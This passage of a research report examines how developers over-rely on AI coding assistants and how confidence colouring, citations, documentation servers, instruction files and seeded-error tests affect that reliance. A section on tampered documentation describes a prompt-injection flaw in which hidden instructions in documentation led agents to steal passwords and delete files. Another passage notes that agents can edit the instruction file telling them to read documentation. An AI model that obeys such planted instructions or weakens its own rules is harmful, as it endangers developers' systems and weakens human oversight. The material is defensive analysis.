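The colours barely affected stated trust. After the experiment, people rated the reliability of the results at 4.1 out of 5 without colours, 3.8 with red only and 4.0 with both. The differences were not statistically significant.

The colours helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions, mostly when the model's answer was wrong. Among participants who began by asking the model for the whole comparison at once, 2 of 19 without colours asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 on the third, when it was wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so on the second choice and 15 of 31 on the third.

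However, the researchers had made the marker unusually good. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice, so red was a strong sign of an error and asking again usually fixed it. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle. Outside the experiment, a developer who asks a model again about a default timeout may get the same wrong answer.

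### Where the colours came from

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a number, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a measurement of 47.2, Spatharioti and colleagues used the probability of the token "47". They coloured the measurement red if the probability was 50% or less, and green if it was higher.

They had to use GPT-3 for this because OpenAI did not then provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 or later models. Steyvers and colleagues did have probabilities for the models they studied, but there is a more basic problem than access. A token's probability measures how predictable the text is, and predictable text can be false. A model trained mostly on old tutorials might give the outdated default of "two minutes" a probability of 95%, and the tool would colour it green.

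Newer models probably make this problem worse. Many work through a question before they reply, and once a number appears in that reasoning, the model is very likely to repeat it, right or wrong. A model that has retrieved a page for the wrong version of Node.js is also very likely to copy the default value from it. A tool would need to estimate doubt from something other than the probability the model assigns to its words.

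Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that token probabilities were a poor guide to errors in code. They asked 30 employees of a large technology company to fix mistakes in three short Python programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, and another had highlights on the tokens with low probability. The third had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, based on how other programmers had earlier fixed the same code.

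| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. People were significantly faster with the third kind of display than with the second, but there was weaker evidence that they were faster with it than with no highlights.

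Low-probability highlights often marked correct code, such as the word `return` or the name of a new variable. A variable can have many reasonable names, so each one has a low probability even though none is wrong. One participant saw so many highlights that they ignored them all.

A default timeout, like the cargo space of an SUV, has one right value and few ways to write it, so token probabilities might work better for questions about documentation than for whole programs. The more successful highlights in the code experiment would be hard to copy because they depended on people having already found the mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that toolmakers could instead learn from large records of programmers' edits.

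Highlights could also make people careless about unmarked code. In one program, changing only the highlighted text was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a rare case. Three of the nine people with those highlights submitted code with that mistake, compared with three of ten and two of eleven in the other groups. These results show no sign that highlights made people careless, but the groups were too small to rule it out.

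### Warnings that lower trust

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting, but chose the colours by hand. They marked statements green if a valid reference supported them and orange if they found conflicting evidence online. The 817 people who saw the highlighting rated their trust 0.157 points lower on the seven-point scale than people who saw plain AI answers.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but their figures support this only for low confidence. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange highlighting alone, which marked low confidence, than with both orange and green, which marked high confidence. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the combination hardly changed it. Li and Aral never showed green without orange, so they did not test whether marking high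 confidence lowers trust on its own.

People who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so their lower trust did not lead them to examine it more closely. In the SUV experiment, red numbers led participants to make more queries. Much of this difference is probably due to the tasks, since the SUV participants had to make a decision and could ask again, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to rate what they saw.

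Ratings by other users can change trust even when they contain no information about accuracy. Li and Aral told 857 people that a certain percentage of users had found an answer helpful, and chose the percentage at random. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. Real ratings would contain some information, but users who haven't checked a default value can only rate how helpful the answer seemed. They also gave 812 people a short description of how AI search works, including its pros and cons, which had no detectable effect on trust on average.

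A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't show which answers are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain text, among other changes, on logic questions from a law school admission test and on numerical estimates. For the estimates, both made people less likely to adopt the model's figure completely, which helps when the figure is wrong but does harm when it is right. The effects differed between the two tasks, so a warning that works for estimates may not work for questions about software.

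A model's clearest warning is a refusal to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, presumably because they often didn't know the answers were made up.

### Links and explanations

Links to sources raise stated trust even when the sources are bad. Li and Aral found that trust was 0.091 points higher among the 785 people who saw links than among those who saw plain AI answers. Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one in some answers made no detectable difference. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that adding random citations to a chatbot's answers also raised trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, either because they found problems or because suspicious people check more.

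Most people probably never discovered the bad links in Li and Aral's experiment. Those shown links made only about one extra click for every three answers, and that count included clicks anywhere on the page. The experiment also left the other links in each answer intact, so it can't show how people would react if every link were broken.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also measured reliance, and its result was more encouraging. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional model, which got half of them wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the model's.

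| What the reply contained | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

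Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet also made wrong answers seem better justified. When there was no explanation, people rated the justification for a wrong answer 3.9 out of 7 with sources and 2.8 without. If Kim and colleagues had not recorded people's final answers, they might have concluded from such ratings that sources make people more gullible.

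Replies from real models usually include an explanation, so the most relevant comparison is between the second and last rows of the table. When replies included an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 6 percentage points, compared with 10 when they didn't. People may be less inclined to open a link when the reply already seems complete. They opened at least one source for about 28% of replies without an explanation and about 24% of those with one, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

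The main limit of links is that people have to read the pages behind them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. Even people who opened a source usually answered incorrectly in these cases, although the pages were mostly accurate and relevant. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant line or trusted the model more than the source.

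Sources seemed to direct people's time towards the questions that most needed checking. When replies had no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds if the model was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong, perhaps because people who found a contradiction stopped to resolve it.

All the sources in this experiment were real. The citations that Seo and colleagues checked often failed to support the answer. Such citations could raise confidence without correcting any errors. If the question were about a software default, a link to the documentation for the wrong version would be worse still, because the page would appear to confirm the wrong answer.

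Explanations can help if they expose a mistake. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave figures that put it at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. While designing their experiments, Spatharioti and colleagues also noticed that the model's inconsistencies were easier to spot when they told it to show its work.

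*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a model asked about a default timeout could meet that condition by quoting the documentation entry and its version number, but not by explaining why two minutes is a sensible default.

Asking a model to justify its answer seems a poor substitute for reading a source. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up requests such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People changed their answers from wrong to right in 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

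### Matching each claim to its evidence

If people don't read the pages behind links, a tool could put the evidence next to each claim. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PaperTrail* with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, the chatbot linked its sentences to passages in the papers. For the other, a tool called PaperTrail split each reply into claims, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the reply had left out.

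Trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail. This is a medium-sized effect (d = 0.44, or a little under half a standard deviation). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

It averaged 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not statistically significant. People had become more sceptical of the model but edited its text no more than before.

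Lack of time is one likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail also scored lower for usability (4.48 out of 7, against 5.05), and some participants found it cluttered. A developer with a deadline might react the same way to a detailed display of evidence.

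PaperTrail may still have reduced overreliance, however. The researchers measured how much people edited, not how many errors they fixed, and leaving a sentence unchanged is a mistake only if the sentence is wrong. Someone who used PaperTrail to find and correct one crucial number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

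### Making people answer or wait first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people commit to their own answer, or wait, before they can see the AI's, so that they think about the question before accepting an answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, these designs have reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations in experiments with one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a trial where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The designs did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably among those who most need help.

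Waiting by itself may achieve little. Despite the ten-second delay in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants never opened a source other than an AI tool. (There was no group without the delay, so it may have helped a little.)

Answering before seeing the model's response makes most sense when people could work out the answer with some thought. A developer who doesn't know a default timeout can only guess, and after guessing "two minutes" might be more willing to accept the same wrong figure from a model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* included a related design that withheld the direct answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note from earlier research that removing direct answers can reduce overreliance, but it often takes people longer and doesn't consistently help them rely on the right answers. They also cite evidence that forcing people to engage with explanations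 can make them less satisfied.

A forced step that adds 30 seconds to each question would take 20 minutes a day from a developer who asks 40 questions. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the step prevents half of the resulting mistakes, it prevents 0.4 mistakes a day, which is worthwhile only if each mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the threshold falls to 10 minutes. A forced step is therefore easier to justify for a weak model, or for a question about security, than for every question a developer asks.

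### Which changes help people tell right from wrong

There is reasonable evidence that two of these changes help people tell right answers from wrong ones: colouring that closely tracks the model's errors, and links to accurate sources, at least for people who read them. Explanations mostly make people more willing to accept answers, while general warnings mostly make them less willing. Ratings can have either effect. Giving evidence for each claim lowered people's stated trust, but nobody has shown that it helps them catch errors.

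A warning that applies to every answer doesn't help developers choose which ones to check. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 5 wrong. Checking an answer takes 3 minutes and catches any error, and an undetected error wastes 120 minutes. A tool marks 14 answers as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones.

| What the developer checks | Time checking | Errors missed | Total time lost |
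|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 5 | 600 minutes |
| 14 answers at random, after a general warning | 42 minutes | 4.3 on average | 558 minutes |
| The 14 marked answers | 42 minutes | 1 | 162 minutes |
| Everything | 300 minutes | 0 | 300 minutes |

The marker in this example is much better than the token probabilities that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested on code. The one error it misses could easily be an outdated default, since a model can assign high confidence to a value that used to be correct. A link to the documentation for the right version could reveal that mistake, but only if the developer opened it.

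## What organisations can do to keep documentation the primary reference

If a model gives a default timeout of two minutes and the Node.js documentation gives 0, a developer has to decide which to follow. Documentation is an organisation's primary reference if developers use it to settle such disagreements. They can still ask a model first and accept most of its answers without checking them.

Employers can decide which questions developers must settle from documentation and what their AI tools can read. Publishers can make the right page easier to find and harder to misread. There is limited evidence for most of these steps. In the tables, "tested" means someone measured the effect of the step or a close equivalent. "Inferred" means the step follows from research on a related question, and "customary" means it is common practice with little evidence either way.

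### Rules and checks for employers

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the questions that developers must settle from documentation | Inferred | A few minutes per check | The list grows until people ignore it |
| Connect assistants to documentation for the version in use | Tested, mostly by vendors | Setup, and more text for the model to process | The agent doesn't look, or reads the wrong version |
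| Require a link to the exact passage in code review | Inferred | A few minutes for the author and reviewer | Nobody opens the link |
| Check automatically for unknown packages and deprecated calls | Customary | False alarms and delays | The code looks valid but relies on a wrong fact |

The list should cover questions where a wrong answer causes no immediate failure, such as those about security defaults, usage limits, deprecations, licences and data handling. The reference for a licence is the text that came with the release. Questions about data handling, such as how long an online service keeps customers' files, should be checked against the provider's current terms.

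A short list of what to check takes little time to follow. If a developer asks 40 questions a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take two hours, but checking only two that are on the list would take six minutes. A fixed list also suits the way people seem to behave, since many participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked either everything or nothing. However, the list could grow long if people add an entry after every incident and never remove any.

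Developers can avoid some of these questions. A program that explicitly sets `server.timeout = 0` will behave the same way on Node.js 12 and 18, whatever the default. This takes one line of code, though the developer still has to know what the setting does.

In code review, a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the program. For a listed question, the author could link to the relevant passage in the documentation, quote the sentence that answers the question and name the version. The quotation would show the reviewer the evidence directly. A link alone would probably achieve little, because most people in the earlier experiments never opened one.

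Some evidence supports showing the source directly. In *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people learning data science a chatbot that showed previews of the forum posts behind its answers, which led people to open the posts. The previews also made the content seem more reliable, which would be a disadvantage if the answer were wrong.

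A coding agent can supply the link and quotation, so developers can easily follow the rule without thinking. A short program could confirm that the quoted words appear on the linked page, but a person would still have to judge whether they answer the question.

The strictest automatic check for packages compares every new name with a company-approved list. Looking names up in the public registry is easier but misses those that attackers have registered. If approval takes a week, developers will look for ways around the list.

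Many languages can be set to treat deprecation warnings as errors, so that a project's tests fail when its code makes a deprecated call. This works only if the tests run that line and the library's maintainers have added a warning. It would not detect that a developer had relied on an old default, because nothing in the code would look unusual.

### Connecting assistants to documentation

Google warns developers that coding agents often suggest old versions of its models and libraries. One reason is that a model's training data ends months before its release. A speaker in *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, Conffab's summary of a talk about Google's attempts to solve this problem, puts the gap at six to twelve months.

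Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services now run documentation servers that agents can search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI tools to find and use outside services. Microsoft's server lets an agent search the documentation, fetch a full page or look for sample code, according to *How we built the Microsoft Learn MCP Server* (Microsoft, 2026). Google re-indexes the pages its server draws on within 24 hours of an update, according to *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* (Kuras, 2026).

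#### What the companies' tests found

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, published by Google, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load when a task calls for it. The skill described Google's current models and libraries and linked to the documentation. They used 117 prompts that asked for code using Gemini, Google's family of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28% of the tests without the skill and at least 95% in every category with it.

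The skill's developers later reported results on GitHub for a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, with and without a documentation server.

| What the model had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.7% |
| Documentation server | 72.6% |
| Skill | 82.9% |
| Both, with revised instructions | 96.3% |

These are large improvements, but Schmid and McDonald counted a reply as a failure only if it used an old library, so code that used the current library incorrectly could still pass. Google also wrote the skill and the prompts, and the developers had revised the instructions before the final test, so the 96.3% may be higher than other companies would see.

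Microsoft's and AWS's evidence consists of demonstrations. In *Improve your agentic developer tools by grounding in Microsoft Learn*, Microsoft (2026) describes giving an agent the same prompt with and without its server. Without the server, the agent searched the web, chose a tool that had been the right choice a year earlier, and spent 15 steps fixing a crash. With it, the agent found the current tool and wrote a working script on the first attempt. The crash came from a conflict between Python packages, so part of the difference may have been bad luck. But the agent chose the outdated tool even though it had searched the web, which is a reason to direct agents to official pages specifically.

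For its demonstration, AWS asked Claude Opus 4.6 how to store embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text or images) on its S3 storage service. AWS describes the model's five solutions as correct but criticises it for leaving out S3 Vectors, a service launched after the model's training data ended. With the server connected, the model recommended S3 Vectors.

The server made the answer more current, but it also replaced a choice of five solutions with a recommendation for S3 Vectors, the company's own new product, which the question hadn't mentioned. Official documentation is a poor authority on whether to buy a product, even though it is the best authority on how the product behaves.

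#### When an agent doesn't look, or reads the wrong text

Agents may ignore documentation available to them. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, gave agents a skill containing the framework's documentation. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents did not open the skill in 56% of cases. Microsoft found that small changes in how it described its tools could substantially change how often agents used them.

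Vercel had more success when it put an index of the documentation in a file that agents read automatically. Next.js cites a pass rate of 100% for this approach, compared with at most 79% for skills. Next.js now ships with its documentation, so that agents read the copy for the installed version. The project has also removed the documentation tools from its MCP server.

Including documentation with the software is probably the best solution to the version problem. A server that returned only the latest Node.js documentation would give an agent working on version 12 the wrong default timeout. Before connecting a server, an employer should test it with several questions whose answers have changed since the version in use.

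Employers should also check what kind of text a server returns. The AWS (2025) documentation server covers blog posts and announcements as well as documentation. Google's server can return a full page, and *Connect to the Developer Knowledge MCP server* explains that it can also return an answer synthesised from several sources. A synthesised answer is another model answer, so the agent should fetch the full page for questions on the list.

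A server also needs ongoing maintenance. When Microsoft renamed one parameter, between 2% and 5% of requests failed until the server accepted both names. Skills can go out of date because copies stay on developers' computers. Schmid and McDonald note that users have to update them by hand and that old ones could eventually do more harm than good.

### Instruction files and llms.txt

AGENTS.md is a file of instructions that coding agents look for in a project's main folder. According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), the networking company Cisco includes one in its template for open-source projects. An employer could use the file to tell agents which version of each library the project uses and which questions they must answer from documentation.

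Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks.

| Type of file | Projects | Change in success rate | p-value |
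|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Popular | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Written by a model | Lesser-known | −2% | 0.37 |
| Written by developers | Lesser-known | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by more than 20% on average. Agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more.

Other research is also mixed. Gao and Chen cite one study that found gains in efficiency and another in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that the efficiency study didn't control for how the instructions reached the agent.

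These results come from different tasks than Vercel's and Google's, which may explain the apparent conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents worked on projects whose code they could read, so an overview of the project gave them little they couldn't find themselves. Vercel and Google gave agents information that was missing from their training. An instruction file is therefore most likely to help if it contains facts an agent couldn't otherwise get, such as where to find the right version of the documentation.

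Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test an instruction to consult documentation. But agents followed the instructions they had, so a short rule to consult it for listed questions is reasonable to try, unlike a long description of the project.

A person should approve every change to AGENTS.md, because an agent could weaken the instruction that tells it to read the documentation. In Gao and Chen's data, agents changed AGENTS.md in 692 proposals, making it one of the documentation files they changed most often.

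#### An index that few tools read

Publishers can also add a file called llms.txt to their website. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in 2024 to give language models a short list of a site's most important pages. The file takes almost no effort to produce, but there is little sign that many models use it.

Linehan (2026) examined 137,210 websites in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* and found that 28% had the file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests. The rest received about 22,000 requests, of which 10.5% came from AI agents and the services that support them, and 1.1% from bots that fetch pages for AI search. No AI tool requested the file from a site that lacked it, so the tools apparently don't check for it.

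The 97% is probably too high for documentation sites, because most of the websites in the sample had no obvious use for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was one of the most frequent readers. Linehan quotes John Mueller of Google, who called the file a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read developer documentation. But the study didn't look at documentation sites separately.

The contents of llms.txt files are often poor. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files, about two-thirds of which came from templates. The files are meant to list pages, but 22.56% had no links. One website's file listed a crawler as blocked when the site's settings allowed it. A documentation publisher that wants an llms.txt file should generate it from the current pages and link to it from places where agents already look.

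### Pages that people and agents can rely on

| Measure for publishers | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the version in each entry | Customary | Keeping old versions online | The reader arrives at another version's page |
| Run the examples before each release | Inferred | Writing and maintaining tests | The text around the example is still wrong |
| Offer plain-text copies of pages | Customary | Small | Pasted copies go out of date |
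| Run a documentation server | Tested by its owners | Running a public service | Agents don't use it |
| Build an assistant that declines when the text gives no answer | Inferred | More unanswered questions | People go to a tool that guesses |

Version labels help only if the reader sees them. Microsoft's server, like many retrieval tools, stores documentation in pieces, so an agent may read part of a long page without seeing the version number at the top. Writing the entry as "0 since version 13; two minutes in version 12" would be safer. Gao and Chen never observed an agent following a link from one document to another, which is another reason to make each entry complete.

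Publishers can test their examples by running them automatically on every release. They could also test defaults with a program that starts a server, reads `server.timeout` and compares it with the documented value. Gao and Chen suggest runnable examples and machine-readable schemas as an idea to test. Ghaleb's schema-based repairs of configuration files give the idea some support.

Organisations can provide plain-text copies of their documentation with little effort. Next.js lets readers add `.md` to the address of any documentation page to get one, and some sites have a "Copy for AI" button. The copies leave out formatting code that a model would otherwise have to process. A developer who saves a copy and reuses it six months later may have the wrong version, so each copy should include the version and date.

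#### Assistants that decline

Many publishers offer an assistant that answers questions from their documentation. If the documentation contains no answer, the assistant should decline to answer and link to the closest page. Retrieval tools don't necessarily work this way. Lei and colleagues designed one that, if it finds no close match for a question, accepts looser and looser matches until it has something to give the model.

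Loose matching may be sensible for general programming advice, which is what Lei and colleagues tested. It's riskier for looking up a default value, because the closest match to a question about one timeout may be the entry for another. In their best system, answers averaged 6.00 out of 10 with the loosest matching and 7.00 with the strictest, but strict matching may have left only the easier questions.

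People may prefer a made-up answer to a refusal, so a publisher that judges its assistant by satisfaction ratings could reward guesses. The publisher should also measure how often the assistant answers questions that the documentation doesn't cover.

### Tampered documentation

An agent that reads documentation may also follow instructions hidden in it. Context7, a widely used service run by Upstash, supplies coding assistants with documentation for many libraries. It let library maintainers add instructions to help assistants interpret the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that researchers at Noma Labs found the service passed these instructions to agents without filtering them.

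According to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use this feature to steal passwords and delete files on a developer's computer. The attack required only a routine documentation request from the developer's agent. The flaw affected versions up to 2.1.2.

This kind of attack seems to be rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl found ten files with what looked like serious attempts to take control of a model, but only four were genuine, and those appeared to come from researchers or jokers. The search relied on a list of known phrases, so it could have missed subtler attempts.

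Employers can reduce the risk by using the maker's server or documentation that comes with the software, though an attacker could still compromise either. Limiting what the agent can do after reading a page is more important. An agent that looks up a timeout setting doesn't need access to passwords or permission to delete files.

Some servers make this separation harder because they do more than supply documentation. The newer AWS server can also carry out more than 15,000 operations on a customer's account. AWS lets companies restrict it to read-only actions, which is sensible for a team that only wants the documentation.

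### A seeded-error test

An employer can measure overreliance among its developers by deliberately giving them some wrong answers. Suppose a company asks 40 developers to answer five questions each while working on a copy of a real project. A test version of their usual assistant answers four correctly and one incorrectly. The wrong answers resemble mistakes that models make, such as an outdated default, and the developers can still open the documentation.

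The developers have to consent first. The company can tell them that some answers will be wrong without revealing which. At the end of each session, it should show the developer the mistake and the correct passage, then delete the copy of the project so that no test code ships. It should also promise not to use the results in performance reviews. The warning is likely to make the test understate overreliance.

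If developers accept 12 of the 40 wrong answers, their overreliance rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. The company can calculate a 95% interval with Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of wrong answers and z is 1.96:

interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The interval is about 18% to 45%. The company can be fairly confident that its developers accept more than a tenth of such errors and fewer than half, but it can't tell whether the true rate is 20% or 40%. If ten of the errors concerned security and developers accepted three of those, the interval for security alone would be about 11% to 60%.

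A test of this size is also poor at detecting improvement. Suppose the company introduces a list of questions that developers must check, then repeats the test with 40 other developers.

| Wrong answers accepted in the second test | 95% interval | Significantly lower than 12 of 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 40 (15%) | 7% to 29% | No |
| 4 of 40 (10%) | 4% to 23% | Only just |
| 0 of 40 (0%) | 0% to 9% | Yes |

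Even if the new rule halved overreliance, the company would probably miss the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, it would need about 120 wrong answers in each test.

A small team might try to reach 40 by giving ten developers four wrong answers each. But someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the others, so the answers would provide less information. If the correlation between one developer's answers were 0.3, the test would be worth only about 21 independent answers:

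40 ÷ (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3) = 21

The interval would then widen to about 15% to 51%. Intervals can widen much more in large datasets. When Gao and Chen allowed for many records coming from the same software projects, one of their intervals became 14 times wider.

The company should also count how many of the 160 right answers developers reject. Suppose the new rule reduces accepted errors from 12 to 4 but raises rejected right answers from 8 to 40. Developers would have become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, would fall from about 2.2 to 2.0.

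Without a matched search group, the test can't show whether developers trust the model more than a search engine.

### When checking the documentation wastes time

A compulsory check prevents only the mistakes that developers would otherwise have accepted. It is therefore worthwhile when

(chance that the model is wrong) × (overreliance rate) × (cost of an accepted error) > cost of checking.

If the model is wrong 5% of the time and developers accept 30% of its errors, they accept a wrong answer on 1.5% of questions. A three-minute check then saves time only if an accepted error would waste more than 200 minutes. Given the uncertainty in the seeded-error test, this threshold could be between about 130 and 330 minutes.

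The ordinary mistake in the earlier examples wasted 120 minutes, so a compulsory check for every question would take more time than it saved. The insecure default created 40 hours of work, 12 times the threshold. This difference is the main argument for requiring the check only for a short list of questions, instead of making a general rule to read the documentation first. As models improve, fewer questions will justify the check, and the company should shorten the list.

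The calculation also assumes that the documentation is right and that a developer can find the answer in three minutes. Some manuals are so incomplete or badly organised that neither is true. A developer may then do better to run the program or read its source code, both of which a model can help with, or to ask the maintainers. The developer should record that the answer describes only the installed version, and report the gap in the documentation to the maintainers.

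A ban on asking models first would probably fail, as Shen and Tamkin's warnings did in their pilot study. Developers who use a model all day are more likely to follow a rule that lets them keep asking it but requires them to consult the documentation twice a day.
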